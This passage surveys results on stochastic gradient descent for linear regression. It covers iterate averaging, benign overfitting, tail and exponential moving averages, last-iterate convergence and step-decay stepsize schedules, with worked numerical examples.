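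This version's bounds are slightly looser, with constants of 4 and 16 on the tail terms where Zou and colleagues have 1. (The printed variance theorem also has λ_j in its last sum where the proof gives λ_j².) But Gaussian inputs need only α = 2, because Meterez and colleagues keep part of the fourth moment inside the contraction. They assume γ ≤ 1/(λ_1 + 2 tr H), which for the spectrum i^(−2) allows steps of up to 0.23 instead of 0.20. For non-Gaussian inputs, the recursion becomes an inequality, the fourth-moment condition bounds the effect of the random inputs, and the rest of the argument still holds.

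### The lower bound

An upper bound that depends on the spectrum in such detail could still be loose. Zou and colleagues show that it is not, apart from constants. For N ≥ 500 and any stepsize below 1/λ_1, the excess risk of the iterate average is at least

(1/50) × bias part + F [σ²/25 + (β/500)((1/(γN)) Σ_(i≤k*) δ_i² + Σ_(i>k*) λ_iδ_i²)].

The lower bound contains all the sums in the upper bound. It holds for each spectrum and each w* separately, a guarantee that a minimax bound such as Mourtada's does not give.

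The lower bound also assumes that the model is well specified, which makes the noise matrix E[ξ²xxᵀ] exactly σ²H, and that the reverse fourth-moment inequality holds with constant β. Only the last term of the bound uses this inequality. The effect of the random inputs only adds error to the noise run, so dropping it gives a lower bound on that run's error. The upper and lower bounds agree up to constants as long as γα tr H is bounded away from 1, where the upper bound diverges.

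The constants in the two bounds are far apart, though, so the theorems are more useful for rates than for numerical estimates. In the worked example with γ = 0.101, the upper bound on the variance error is 0.017σ² and the lower bound is 0.00017σ², a hundred times smaller. The actual value, computed almost exactly from the recursions, is about 0.0024σ². F, at 0.0042, estimates the coefficient of σ² better than either bound, but is too high by a factor of about 1.8.

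Because the upper bound allows misspecified models, it also applies when labels come from more than one source. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, consider training sets in which a share p of the labels comes from a flawed teacher model with weights w* + Δ. SGD approaches the best weights for the mixture, w* + pΔ, so its excess risk on real data levels off near p²⟨Δ, HΔ⟩ no matter how many samples it uses. At p = 0.1, that is 1% of the teacher's excess risk.

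The mixing also makes labels less predictable, because the two sources label the same input differently. Under the fourth-moment condition, this acts like extra label noise with variance at most αp(1 − p)⟨Δ, HΔ⟩. This noise term is multiplied by F and disappears as N grows. Li and Zou prove their main bounds for the last iterate with a decaying stepsize, where the same effective dimension appears with N/log N in place of N. They find the same floor for averaged SGD.

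### Which spectra give a vanishing error?

For the bound to vanish, k* must grow more slowly than N, and the sum of the squared tail eigenvalues must fall faster than 1/N. Zou and colleagues work out four cases with a constant stepsize and bounded ‖w_0 − w*‖. The bias part is then at most ‖w_0 − w*‖²/(γN), so it shrinks at least as fast as the variance part, which sets the rate.

| Spectrum | Head directions k*, up to constants | Excess risk at most of order |
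|---|---|---|
| N^r eigenvalues equal to N^(−r); the rest of d = N^q share a total variance of 1 | N^r | N^(r−1) + N^(1−q) |
| i^(−a), a > 1 | N^(1/a) | N^(1/a − 1) |
| i^(−1) ln^(−β)(i + 1), β > 1 | N / ln^β N | 1 / ln^β N |
| e^(−i) | ln N | (ln N) / N |

For a = 2 the rate is N^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The error falls faster when the eigenvalues decay faster, and with exponential decay it is within a logarithmic factor of 1/N, the rate for a problem with a fixed number of parameters. These rates assume a constant stepsize and nothing about the target except its norm. The more general power laws of scaling-law theory apply when the target has a source exponent and the stepsize can be tuned to N.

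For any fixed spectrum with finite tr H, including those in the last three rows, F tends to zero as N grows. This is because each direction contributes at most 1/N, which vanishes, and at most γλ_i, which has a finite sum over all directions. Averaged SGD therefore learns any target of finite length under any fixed spectrum that the theorem covers, and the spectrum affects only the rate.

In the first row, the spectrum changes with N. The error does not vanish if r = 1, when there are as many strong directions as samples, or if q = 1, when there are too few weak directions to dilute the noise.

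### Does SGD overfit at all?

Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate benign overfitting with a simulation. They ran averaged SGD on Gaussian inputs in d = 2,000 dimensions, varying only the spectrum of the input covariance. They set σ² = 1 and the i-th coordinate of w* equal to 1/i, and averaged the training and test errors over 20 runs.

- With λ_i = i^(−1), the training error fell below the noise level, and SGD predicted new data poorly.
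- With λ_i = i^(−1) ln^(−2) i, the training error again fell well below the noise level, but the excess risk went towards zero.
- With λ_i = i^(−2), the excess risk also went towards zero, but SGD tended to lose its fit to the training labels.

Only the middle case is benign overfitting. The case λ_i = i^(−1) is ordinary, harmful overfitting. Its trace grows like ln d, so no fixed stepsize satisfies the theorem's condition in every dimension. With λ_i = i^(−2), there is hardly any overfitting. Zhao and colleagues describe this case as forgetting noisy labels rather than interpolating them.

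When SGD processes sample s, the label noise ξ_s changes the weights by γξ_s x_s, and so changes the prediction at x_s by γ‖x_s‖²ξ_s. On average this change is γ tr(H) ξ_s, which is one sixth of the noise at the stepsize of the worked example. The averaged weights include the change only from step s onwards, which halves its weight for a typical sample. Even without forgetting, they therefore fit at most one twelfth of the noise in a typical label. The expected training error of a well-specified model is then at least (11/12)²σ², about 0.84σ², for any spectrum. A single pass needs larger steps to fit the labels much more closely.

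The spectrum determines how much of that twelfth remains, because later samples overwrite the correction in the head directions but not in the tail. With ten strong directions and 999,990 weak ones, half of the input's squared length lies in the tail, and the averaged weights fit about 5% of the noise in each label. With λ_i = i^(−2) and N = 10,000, only 2% of the squared length lies in the tail. SGD then fits about 0.4% of the noise, and its training error stays within 1% of σ².

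## What happens with a constant stepsize if only the later iterates are kept?

Most of the initial error in a full average comes from the first few iterates. Tail averaging therefore runs SGD for s steps, called the burn-in, and averages only the N iterates that follow. Developers of language models do something similar when they average recent checkpoints. When N = 1, the average is just the last iterate.

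### Dropping the early steps

We can see what a burn-in should achieve from gradient descent on the true risk, where discarding the first s iterates multiplies the error along v_i in the average of the next N iterates by (1 − γλ_i)^s. This factor falls exponentially with s in the head, but in the tail, where γλ_i s is below 1, it stays close to 1 and the burn-in hardly helps.

The gain therefore depends on where the initial error lies. In the earlier worked example, λ_i = i^(−2), the i-th coordinate of w* is 1/i, and γ = 0.101. With 10,000 samples, gradient descent leaves a bias of about 0.000032 under full averaging and 0.000008 under tail averaging with s = N = 5,000. Both biases shrink like the number of samples to the power −3/2, so this factor of four does not grow in longer runs. The shorter window also averages out less label noise, which makes the variance error about 1.9 times larger.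 At σ² = 1 the variance error dominates, so the tail average is worse. It does better when the labels are clean or when most of the initial error is in the head.

When Zou and colleagues retuned the stepsize in simulations with 200 dimensions, two spectra and three targets, averaging the second half of the run beat averaging all of it.

Their theorem for tail averages uses two cutoffs. As before, k* counts the eigenvalues that are at least 1/(γN), where N is now the length of the window. A second number, k†, counts those that are at least 1/(γ(s + N)). Up to constants, the label noise contributes σ² times

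k*/N + γ Σ_(k*<i≤k†) λ_i + (s + N)γ² Σ_(i>k†) λ_i².

Noise has had time to build up fully in the directions between the two cutoffs, but the window is too short to average it out. If s is proportional to N, this expression has the same order as the factor F from full averaging.

### Where the head's error goes

The random inputs add a further error, even when the labels have no noise. Here the 2021 bounds disagree. For s proportional to N, the upper bound contains the term

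F × (1/(γN)) Σ_(i≤k†) δ_i²,

which comes from error that starts in the head. The lower bound has no such term. Zou and colleagues conjectured that the upper bound was the loose one, since a long burn-in ought to remove whatever starts in the head.

Zhao and colleagues proved in November 2026 that both bounds are loose. At each step, the randomness of the input spreads some of the current error over all directions. For Gaussian inputs, an error along one eigenvector adds γ²λ_i times the current excess risk to the mean squared error along every other eigenvector v_i. This added error decays along fast directions during the rest of the burn-in, but is still there along slow directions when averaging starts.

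The size of this leftover is easy to estimate. While a head direction loses its squared error δ_j², the excess risks it causes add up to about δ_j²/(2γ) over the run. A slow direction v_i therefore receives a squared error of about γλ_iδ_j²/2, which raises the excess risk by γλ_i²δ_j²/2. Summing over all pairs gives

(γ/2) × Σ_(j≤k*) δ_j² × Σ_(i>k*) λ_i².

Zhao and colleagues add this term, up to constants, to the lower bound. The 2021 proof of that bound discarded all the error scattered during the burn-in. The proof of the upper bound kept that error but treated it as if none of it decayed.

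Their two-dimensional example shows the effect in isolation. The inputs are Gaussian with H = diag(1, 1/(4γN)), the labels are noiseless, the initial error is 1 along the first direction and 0 along the second, and s = N. The error along the first direction decays within a few multiples of 1/γ steps. By then, the squared error along the second has grown to about 1/(8N), and little of it decays before the run ends. The excess risk of the tail average is about 0.015/(γN²) for small γ. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is at least 1/(512γN²), or half that if the risk is defined with a factor of 1/2, as in their paper. For γ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the excess risk is about 2 × 10^(−9), while the 2021 lower bound is about 10^(−923).

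The 2021 upper bound has the right order in this example. It fails when there are no slow directions. If all d eigenvalues are at least 1/(γN), the upper bound never falls below a multiple of d‖w_0 − w*‖²/(γN²), however long the burn-in. In the new bound, the error scattered among fast directions is of order

(1/N²) Σ_(i,j≤k*) λ_jδ_j² (1 − γ min(λ_i, λ_j))^(2s−2) min(s, 1/(γ|λ_i − λ_j|)).

Error that starts along v_j and moves to v_i decays at the slower of the two directions' rates, so it is still exponentially small in s. The last factor is the number of steps over which such transfers matter.

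For power-law spectra, the two parts of F, k*/N and Nγ² Σ_(i>k*) λ_i², have the same order. The 2021 upper bound is therefore tight up to constants when s is proportional to N, and the conjecture fails for these spectra, which are the ones scaling-law theory uses.

### When the new bounds match

The estimate above follows each piece of error through one transfer. But scattered error raises the excess risk, which causes more scattering. Zhao and colleagues control this chain with two quantities:

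k(h) = Σ λ_i² (1 − γλ_i)^(2h)

φ_t = Σ λ_i² [ (1/N) Σ_m (1 − γλ_i)^(m−t) ]², where m runs from max(s, t) to s + N − 1.

Suppose the random input at step r adds the matrix H to the squared errors. Then k(h) is the excess risk that remains from this disturbance h steps later, and φ_r is what it contributes to the excess risk of the final average. The feedback ratio is

χ = αγ² max_r [ Σ_(t>r) k(t − r − 1) φ_t ] / φ_r.

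The numerator adds up the effects of the further disturbances that the first one causes. If χ < 1, the total effect, including the direct one, is at most 1/(1 − χ) times the direct effect. The upper bound requires χ < 1, but the lower bound holds without this condition for any γ ≤ 1/(2λ_1). The two bounds match up to constants as long as χ is bounded away from 1.

Two rules for choosing the stepsize guarantee χ ≤ 1/2. The first works for every spectrum but depends on the length of the run:

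γ ≤ min( 1/(2λ_1), 1/√(8α(s + N − 2) tr(H²)) ).

For λ_i = i^(−2), Gaussian inputs and 10,000 steps, this allows γ up to about 0.002, a fiftieth of the stepsize in the worked example.

The second rule covers spectra that lie between θΛi^(−a) and Λi^(−a) for constants θ and Λ. It allows a single stepsize for runs of any length:

γ ≤ min( 1/(2Λ), 1/(4αD tr H) ),

where D depends only on a and θ. For these spectra, k(h) decays like h^(−(2−1/a)), so halving the lag h multiplies k by a bounded factor, and D is a bound on that factor. The proof's value of D is very pessimistic. For λ_i = i^(−2) it is about 16,000, which limits γ to 0.000003, and the first rule then allows larger steps in any run shorter than about 4 billion steps. The factor itself tends to 2^1.5, or about 2.8, at long lags, so the condition probably holds at much larger stepsizes than the proof guarantees.

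Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because a formula that uses only the spectrum, the stepsize, α and β cannot match the risk in every problem. Zhao and colleagues compare two one-dimensional problems with noiseless labels and E[x²] = 1. In the first, x is standard Gaussian, with fourth moment 3. In the second, x is 0 half the time and otherwise ±√2, with fourth moment 2. Both satisfy the fourth-moment conditions with α = 3 and β = 1, so such a formula gives them the same value at any given stepsize. But the expected squared error shrinks per step by a factor of 1 − 2γ + 3γ² in the first problem and 1 − 2γ + 2γ² in the second. With γ = 0.1, these factors are 0.83 and 0.82, and after a burn-in of 1,000 steps the two risks differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

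Zhao and colleagues say the proof ideas came out of brainstorming with two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The authors then simplified, reorganised and verified the proofs.

### Moving averages

A tail average needs a starting point, and to choose s well one must know how long the run will be. An exponential moving average avoids this. It updates a running average at every step by

w̄_t = q w̄_(t−1) + (1 − q) w_(t−1),

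where q is slightly below 1, so that older iterates gradually lose weight. Developers of image generators based on diffusion models commonly use it. Li and Gu (2025), in *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average*, proved bounds for it in linear regression.

Let N now be the total number of steps again. Up to constants, the label noise contributes

σ² Σ_i min(1 − q, γλ_i, Nγ²λ_i²),

the same as for a tail average over 1/(1 − q) iterates. The bias along v_i falls exponentially in N, like the slower of q^N and (1 − γλ_i)^N. A larger q thus averages out more noise but forgets the starting point more slowly. With q = 0.999, the moving average behaves like a window of 1,000 iterates, and after 10,000 steps the starting weights w_0 have a weight of only 0.000045 in it. The bounds of Li and Gu disagree about error that starts in the head, just as the 2021 bounds for tail averages do. Zhao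 and colleagues point out the parallel but prove their result only for tail averages.

### The noise floor of the last iterate

If we set q = 0, the moving average becomes a single iterate, and the noise term becomes σ² Σ min(γλ_i, Nγ²λ_i²). As N grows, the noise term approaches γσ² tr(H) rather than zero.

For Gaussian inputs, we can compute the limit exactly from the recursion for m_(t,i), the mean squared error along v_i. Once the errors have settled, m_(t+1,i) = m_(t,i), and the recursion gives

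m_i = γ(r + σ²) / (2(1 − γλ_i)),

where r is the excess risk. For small γ, every direction ends up with nearly the same squared error, about γσ²/2, regardless of its eigenvalue. Directions with small eigenvalues only take longer to get there. Multiplying by λ_i and summing gives

r = σ²S/(1 − S), where S = (1/2) Σ γλ_i/(1 − γλ_i).

This is approximately γσ² tr(H)/2 when γ is small. For other inputs and a well-specified model, the floor lies between γσ² tr(H)/2 and γσ² tr(H)/(1 − γα tr H). The upper limit follows from the upper bound on the noise run in Zou and colleagues' proof.

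In the worked example, the floor is 0.098σ². After 10,000 steps, the last iterate's variance error is within 2% of this floor. The average of all iterates then has a variance error of 0.0024σ², about forty times smaller.

A smaller stepsize lowers the floor but slows down learning. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, bound the sum of both effects for inputs of bounded length. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk of the last iterate is at most of order

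‖w_0 − w*‖²/(γN) + γσ² tr(H).

With γ proportional to 1/√N, both terms are of order 1/√N. The theorem also covers other smooth convex losses, with the mean squared length of the gradient at the optimum replacing σ² tr(H). Shrinking the stepsize during the run is the usual way to do better in regression.

### Noiseless labels

When y = ⟨w*, x⟩ exactly, the floor disappears, and the question becomes how fast the last iterate converges at a constant stepsize. Suppose that ‖x‖² is at most R². Then R² bounds the curvature of the loss on any single sample, so it is the smoothness constant of the problem. A step on input x multiplies the prediction error on that input by 1 − γ‖x‖². At γ = 1/R², a step on an input of length R therefore fits its sample exactly, and researchers call this the greedy stepsize. If all inputs have length R, SGD with this stepsize is the randomized version of Kaczmarz's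 1937 method for solving linear equations. For γ between 1/R² and 2/R², a step on an input of length R overshoots but still reduces the error on that sample.

Each step lowers the expected squared distance to w* by at least γ(2 − γR²) times the excess risk r_t. The average of the r_t over N steps is therefore at most of order 1/N, and so is the smallest r_t.

The last iterate is harder to bound because the expected excess risk r_t can increase from one step to the next. For example, the inputs might be Gaussian with covariance eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, with γ = 0.1 and an initial error of 1 along the second direction only. One step reduces the error along that direction very slightly but introduces some along the first, where the same error adds a thousand times as much to the risk, so r_t rises by about 1%. A bound on the last iterate has to show that r_t is not unusually high at the final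 step.

*Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime* (Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) proves that the last iterate of SGD, started at zero with stepsize 1/(4R² ln N), has an excess risk of at most 6R²‖w*‖² ln N / N. The paper removes the logarithms from both the stepsize and the bound when the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as 1/(i ln i), under slightly stronger conditions on the inputs and w*.

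Progress was slower at the greedy stepsize, where Evron and colleagues obtained a rate of N^(−1/4). Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, proved N^(−1/2) for all smooth convex losses, not just squared error. Dereziński and Dong (2026) used the linearity of the updates to reach N^(−3/4), and then 1/N in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. At N = 10,000, ignoring constants, these four rates are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

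The 1/N result covered stepsizes up to 1/R². In October 2026, Schliserman and Koren extended it to every constant stepsize below 2/R², with the bound

(10 − γR²) ‖w_0 − w*‖² / (γ(2 − γR²)³ N).

At the greedy stepsize this equals 9R²‖w_0 − w*‖²/N. No bound that depends only on γ, N and ‖w_0 − w*‖ can have a better rate, because if the initial error is 1 along a direction with eigenvalue 1/(2γN), N steps leave an excess risk of at least about 0.18/(γN).

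### Deleting updates

Schliserman and Koren compare SGD with copies of itself that skip some updates. After step t, a copy that used the same samples but skipped update r has made t − 1 updates on independent samples. Its weights therefore have the same distribution as those of ordinary SGD after t − 1 updates, whichever update was skipped. So the expected drop in squared distance to w* at step t equals the expected effect of deleting any one of the t updates, and therefore the average of all t effects.

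In linear regression, the original and its copies go through the same linear maps after the deletion, so one can add up the effects of the deletions. Schliserman and Koren bound the total by a constant that does not grow with t. The average effect is therefore at most of order 1/t, and so is the drop at the last step. This drop is at least γ(2 − γR²) times the excess risk just before that step, so the excess risk is also at most of order 1/t.

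For other smooth convex losses, the effects are no longer additive, so the proof deletes blocks of updates instead. If the copy skips h consecutive updates, it has the distribution of SGD h steps earlier. After the block, both runs take steps on the same samples, and each step brings them closer together by an amount that depends on how much their gradients differ. At the end of the block they are only as far apart as SGD moves in h steps, which limits the sum of the later gradient differences. The typical size of the gradient therefore cannot change much between steps t − h and t.

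Schliserman and Koren apply this with h = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to compare the last gradient with the average over a large part of the run. There are only about log₂ N such block lengths, so the comparison worsens the bound by logarithmic factors, whereas earlier proofs worsened it by powers of N. The final bound has a factor of log³ N, and they leave open whether it is necessary.

### Faster rates for a fixed spectrum

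The example that rules out a rate better than 1/N places the error in a direction with eigenvalue 1/(2γN), so the problem changes with N. For a fixed spectrum and target, the error can fall faster than 1/N.

Berthier, Bach and Gaillard studied this case in *Tight nonparametric convergence rates for stochastic gradient descent under the noiseless linear model* (2020). As Varre and colleagues describe it, they obtained rates faster than 1/N under conditions on the spectrum and the target, but only for the best iterate of the run. Varre and colleagues proved such rates for the last iterate. For λ_i = i^(−a), source exponent b > a + 1 and a small enough constant stepsize, their conditions translate into an excess risk that falls like N^(−p) for any p below

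min( (b − 1)/a, 2 − 1/a ).

The first number comes from the part of the target that SGD has not yet learned, since the signal beyond the first (γN)^(1/a) directions is about N^(−(b−1)/a). The second comes from the scattering that Zhao and colleagues found in tail averages. The first few steps spread some of the head's error over all directions, and the share in the slow directions decays only like N^(−(2−1/a)).

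In the worked example, a = 2 and b = 4, so both numbers equal 3/2. Ignoring constants, the excess risk at N = 10,000 is about 0.000001, a hundredth of the worst-case rate. An easier target would not improve the exponent. With Gaussian inputs, even a w* that lies entirely along the first eigenvector leaves an error of order N^(−3/2), because SGD moves part of the initial error into the slow directions.

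## What error does the last iterate make when the stepsize decays?

With a constant stepsize, label noise keeps the last iterate's excess risk at about γσ² tr(H)/2. A decaying schedule starts with large steps, when most of the learning happens, and ends with small ones, which remove much of the noise accumulated in the weights. The final error depends on how the stepsize decays.

### Step decay in finite dimensions

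*The Step Decay Schedule* (Ge, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) compares two families of stepsize schedules for problems with fewer weights than samples. A polynomial schedule uses a stepsize of A/(B + t^p) at step t, with p between 1/2 and 1. Step decay splits the run into about log N equal phases and halves the stepsize after each one.

The best achievable rate is about σ²d/N. Let κ be R² divided by the smallest eigenvalue, where R² again measures the size of the inputs. For every κ, Ge and colleagues construct a problem on which the last iterate's excess risk is at least σ²dκ/(32N) under every polynomial schedule, for all N ≥ κ^(4/3). Step decay with an initial stepsize of 1/(2R²) has a variance error of at most 8σ²d log N/N on every problem. Its bias error shrinks exponentially in N/κ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

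Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the smallest is 1/κ. The stepsizes must add up to at least a few multiples of κ, or SGD won't learn the slow direction, the one with the smallest eigenvalue. A polynomial schedule that meets this requirement decays so gradually that its last steps are still of size κ/N, up to constants. The noise along the fast direction, where the eigenvalue is 1, is about half the last stepsize times σ², so it is also of order κσ²/N. With step decay, the stepsizes in the first phase alone add up to γN/log N, so the last steps can be far smaller.

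In a two-dimensional test with 160,000 steps, the error of tuned polynomial schedules grew in proportion to κ as κ rose from 50 to 400, while the error of step decay did not grow. Polynomial schedules do worse still when eigenvalues can be arbitrarily small. For every N, there is a problem on which their error is of order σ²d/(√N log N), while step decay is still guaranteed a rate of d log N/N.

Step decay requires knowing N in advance. Ge and colleagues show that no choice of stepsizes below 1/(2R²) avoids this, because for any such choice there is a problem on which SGD keeps returning to iterates whose excess risk exceeds σ²d/N by a factor of order κ/log κ. They saw a similar effect when they trained a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10. An exponentially decaying schedule tuned for 100 epochs ended with a test error of 7.6%, against 10.2% and 11.6% for two polynomial schedules. But after 33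 epochs its error was 14.4%, while a schedule tuned for 33 epochs had reached 10.4%.

All these guarantees grow with d, so they become uninformative once d exceeds N.

### Replacing the dimension

Wu and colleagues replaced d by an effective dimension. Their algorithm runs SGD with stepsize γ_0 for s steps and then halves the stepsize every K steps, where

K = (N − s)/log₂(N − s), rounded up.

The first halving comes K steps after the first s, so SGD takes s + K steps at full size. Let k* be the number of eigenvalues that are at least 1/(γ_0K), and k† the number that are at least 1/(γ_0(s + K)). The effective dimension is

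d_eff = k* + γ_0K Σ_(k*<i≤k†) λ_i + γ_0²K(s + K) Σ_(i>k†) λ_i².

For γ_0 < 1/(3α tr(H) log₂(s + K)), Wu and colleagues prove that

variance error ≤ [8σ²/(1 − αγ_0 tr H)] × d_eff/K

and that, up to constants,

bias error ≤ (1/(γ_0K)) Σ_(i≤k*) q_iδ_i² + Σ_(i>k*) λ_iq_iδ_i² + log₂(s + K) × E × d_eff/K,

where

q_i = (1 − γ_0λ_i)^(2(s+K))

E = (1/(γ_0(s + K))) Σ_(i≤k†) δ_i² + Σ_(i>k†) λ_iδ_i².

The first two terms of the bias bound contain the error that gradient descent would leave after the full-size steps. E is roughly the average excess risk of the noiseless run during those steps, and it acts like extra label noise, as τ² does for averaged SGD.

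For a well-specified model with γ_0 < 1/λ_1 and K ≥ 10, they also prove lower bounds:

variance error ≥ (σ²/400) × d_eff/K

bias error ≥ Σ λ_i(1 − γ_0λ_i)^(2(s+2K)) δ_i² + (β/1200) × Σ_(i>k†) λ_iδ_i² × d_eff/K.

Each part of d_eff covers the noise along one range of directions. Where λ_i ≥ 1/(γ_0K), the smaller steps remove most of the noise that the large steps added, leaving about σ²/K. Between the two cutoffs, there are enough large steps for the noise to level off at about γ_0λ_iσ²/2, but the smaller steps are too small in total to remove it. Below both cutoffs, the noise is still building up when the stepsize starts to fall, and it contributes about γ_0²(s + K)λ_i²σ².

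If the decay starts immediately (s = 0), the two cutoffs coincide and d_eff becomes k* + (γ_0K)² Σ_(i>k*) λ_i². This is the effective dimension of averaged SGD with N replaced by K = N/log₂ N, the effective sample size N_eff. For N = 4,096, N_eff is about 341. The stepsizes add up to about 2γ_0N_eff, so the schedule moves the weights about as far as 2N_eff steps of full size would. The lower bound on the variance error also contains the logarithm, so it is a real disadvantage of this schedule.

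### A worked example

The table uses N = 4,096 and s = 2,048, which gives K = 187, with Gaussian inputs and λ_i = i^(−2). As before, the i-th coordinate of w* is 1/i and SGD starts at zero. In this setting, the theorem allows stepsizes up to 0.0061. Only the bias bound requires this limit. The variance bound holds for any γ_0 below 1/(α tr H), or about 0.2, so the table also includes 0.101, the stepsize of the earlier examples. The last three rows come from solving the recursions for the squared errors approximately.

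| Quantity | γ_0 = 0.0061 | γ_0 = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|
| k* and k† | 1 and 3 | 4 and 15 |
| Effective dimension d_eff | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| d_eff/K | 0.0082 | 0.039 |
| Variance error | 0.0021σ² | 0.01σ² |
| Variance error with no decay | 0.0046σ² | 0.096σ² |
| Bias error | 0.0028 | 0.00004 |

With γ_0 = 0.101, the decay removes about nine tenths of the noise. With γ_0 = 0.0061, it removes only about half, because such small steps let in little noise to begin with. The smaller stepsize gives the lower total error at σ² = 1, but at σ² = 0.01 its error is almost twenty times larger than that of the larger stepsize. So the theorem's limit on γ_0 rules out the better of the two stepsizes when the labels have little noise.

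In this example, d_eff/K overestimates the coefficient of σ² by a factor of about four. The theorems' bounds are much looser. At γ_0 = 0.0061, they place the variance error between 0.00002σ² and 0.067σ². With the constants from the proof, the bound on the bias error is about 8.7, although always predicting zero has an excess risk of only 1.08.

### Why little noise survives

The proof for the noise run begins like the one for averages. The ceiling on its squared errors still holds when the stepsize shrinks, and feeding it back into the recursion bounds the variance error along v_i by a multiple of

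σ²λ_i² Σ_t γ_t² Π_(j>t) (1 − γ_jλ_i)².

Each term measures how much noise from one label remains at the end of the run. Late labels contribute little because γ_t² is small. Early labels have a large γ_t², but along the head directions, the many sizeable steps that follow make the product tiny.

Consider a phase with stepsize g, and let z = gλ_iK. The later phases have stepsizes g/2, g/4 and so on, which add up to about gK over all their steps. They shrink the squared error that the phase leaves behind by a factor of about e^(−2z). The phase therefore contributes about

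(σ²/K) × (z/2)(1 − e^(−2z)) e^(−2z)

to the final error. This is negligible when z is large, because SGD forgets the noise, and falls like z² when z is small, because little noise enters. Since z halves from one phase to the next, only a few phases matter, and their total is a constant times σ²/K.

In the example with γ_0 = 0.101, z along the first eigenvector falls from 18.9 in the first phase to 0.02 in the last. More than four fifths of the noise left at the end comes from the three phases with stepsizes γ_0/16, γ_0/32 and γ_0/64. For a direction with a smaller eigenvalue, most of the remaining noise comes from earlier phases. A geometric schedule therefore works for every head direction even when the eigenvalues are unknown, but each direction gets only N/log N steps at a suitable stepsize.

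### How the bias proof works

A bound on the sum of the errors over the run was enough for averages, but the last iterate requires a bound on r_t, the excess risk of the noiseless run at a single step.

Wu and colleagues start with a single phase of n steps at a constant stepsize γ. Let g_t be the excess risk that gradient descent on the true risk would have after t steps. The randomness of the input at step j + 1 adds squared errors of at most αγ²r_jλ_i along each v_i, and these then decay. Since λ(1 − γλ)^(2m) is at most 1/(γ(m + 1)), summing over all earlier steps gives

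r_t ≤ g_t + αγ tr(H) Σ_(j<t) r_j/(t − j).

This inequality bounds the risk by a weighted sum of its own earlier values. To solve it, Wu and colleagues use a device from Varre and colleagues' work on noiseless labels. Define S_n = Σ_(t<n) r_t/(n − t) and insert the inequality for each r_t. This produces a double sum, which the identity

1/((n − t)(t − j)) = [1/(n − t) + 1/(t − j)]/(n − j)

turns back into a multiple of S_n:

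S_n ≤ Σ_(t<n) g_t/(n − t) + 2αγ tr(H) log₂(n) S_n.

If the factor in front of S_n on the right is below 1, one can move that term to the left and divide. This is why the permitted stepsize contains a logarithm. With the theorem's stepsize, the result for a phase of n steps and any k is

r_n ≤ 6 × [(1/(γn)) Σ_(i≤k) δ_i² + Σ_(i>k) λ_iδ_i²].

To combine the phases, the proof substitutes the bound on r_t into the recursion for the full matrix of squared errors, which bounds the error in the weights after the s + K full-size steps. Applying the one-phase bound to the next K steps already gives the theorem's bias bound. The proof then only needs to show that the remaining phases don't increase the excess risk much. Their stepsizes shrink so fast that together they can multiply it by at most e. In the worked example, the guaranteed reduction in bias therefore comes entirely from the first 2,422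 of the 4,096 steps.

### Where the bounds disagree

The upper bound on the bias error has a factor of log₂(s + K) that the lower bound lacks. This factor comes from summing the one-phase bounds on r_t, which fall like 1/(γt), over the full-size steps. But the squared-distance argument of Meterez and colleagues bounds the sum of the r_t without a logarithm. Wu and colleagues conjectured that a tighter analysis could remove the logarithm.

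It took only one more paper. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, proved for s = 0 and γ_0 < 1/(4α tr H) that, up to constants,

bias error ≤ Σ λ_iδ_i² Π_t (1 − γ_tλ_i)² + α[(1/(γ_0N_eff)) Σ_(i≤k*) δ_i² + Σ_(i>k*) λ_iδ_i²] × d_eff/N_eff.

The first sum is now exactly the excess risk of gradient descent with the same stepsizes, and it also appears in the lower bound. The logarithm has gone from the stepsize limit as well. With Gaussian inputs and λ_i = i^(−2), the limit is 0.051, about eight times the earlier one. (The paper's printed schedule halves the stepsize every log N steps, but the results need phases of N/log N steps.)

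The one remaining difference between the bounds is that the bracket in the upper bound includes error that starts in the head, and the corresponding term of the lower bound does not. This difference does not matter when the signal-to-noise ratio Σ λ_iδ_i²/σ² is bounded. Head eigenvalues are at least 1/(γ_0N_eff), so the bracket is at most Σ λ_iδ_i², and the label noise then dominates it up to constants. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) still relies on these bounds in its June 2026 revision and notes that they match under the same condition.

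For clean labels, the best guide is the result of Zhao and colleagues on tail averages. Their theorems assume a constant stepsize, but the scattering they found, from the head into slow directions, happens during the early steps, which are also large here. For Gaussian inputs, the same estimate as for tail averages gives a contribution of order

γ_0 × Σ_(j≤k†) δ_j² × Σ_(i>k†) λ_i².

The published lower bounds for decaying stepsizes omit this term. For power-law spectra and s = 0, the term has the same order as the head's part of the upper bound without the logarithm, so the upper bound should be the correct one in that case. If every eigenvalue is above the cutoff, there are no directions in which the scattered error can persist, and the upper bound should be too large.

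### Geometric against polynomial decay, problem by problem

Ge and colleagues compared schedules on the worst problem for each, so polynomial decay might still do better on other problems, perhaps on most of them. Wu and colleagues addressed this by bounding the error of both schedules on each problem. Their polynomial schedule also keeps the stepsize at γ_0 for the first s steps, and then uses γ_0/(t − s)^p, with p between 0 and 1.

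Its variance error has a lower bound of the same general form, but the head directions cost more. Up to constants that depend on p, and for p below 1, a direction with γ_0λ_i above about N^(p−1) contributes

(σ²/N) × max(γ_0λ_iN^(1−p), p log N).

Under geometric decay it contributes (σ²/N) × log N. For any fixed p > 0, this is no larger up to constants, and when N is large it is much smaller for directions with large eigenvalues.

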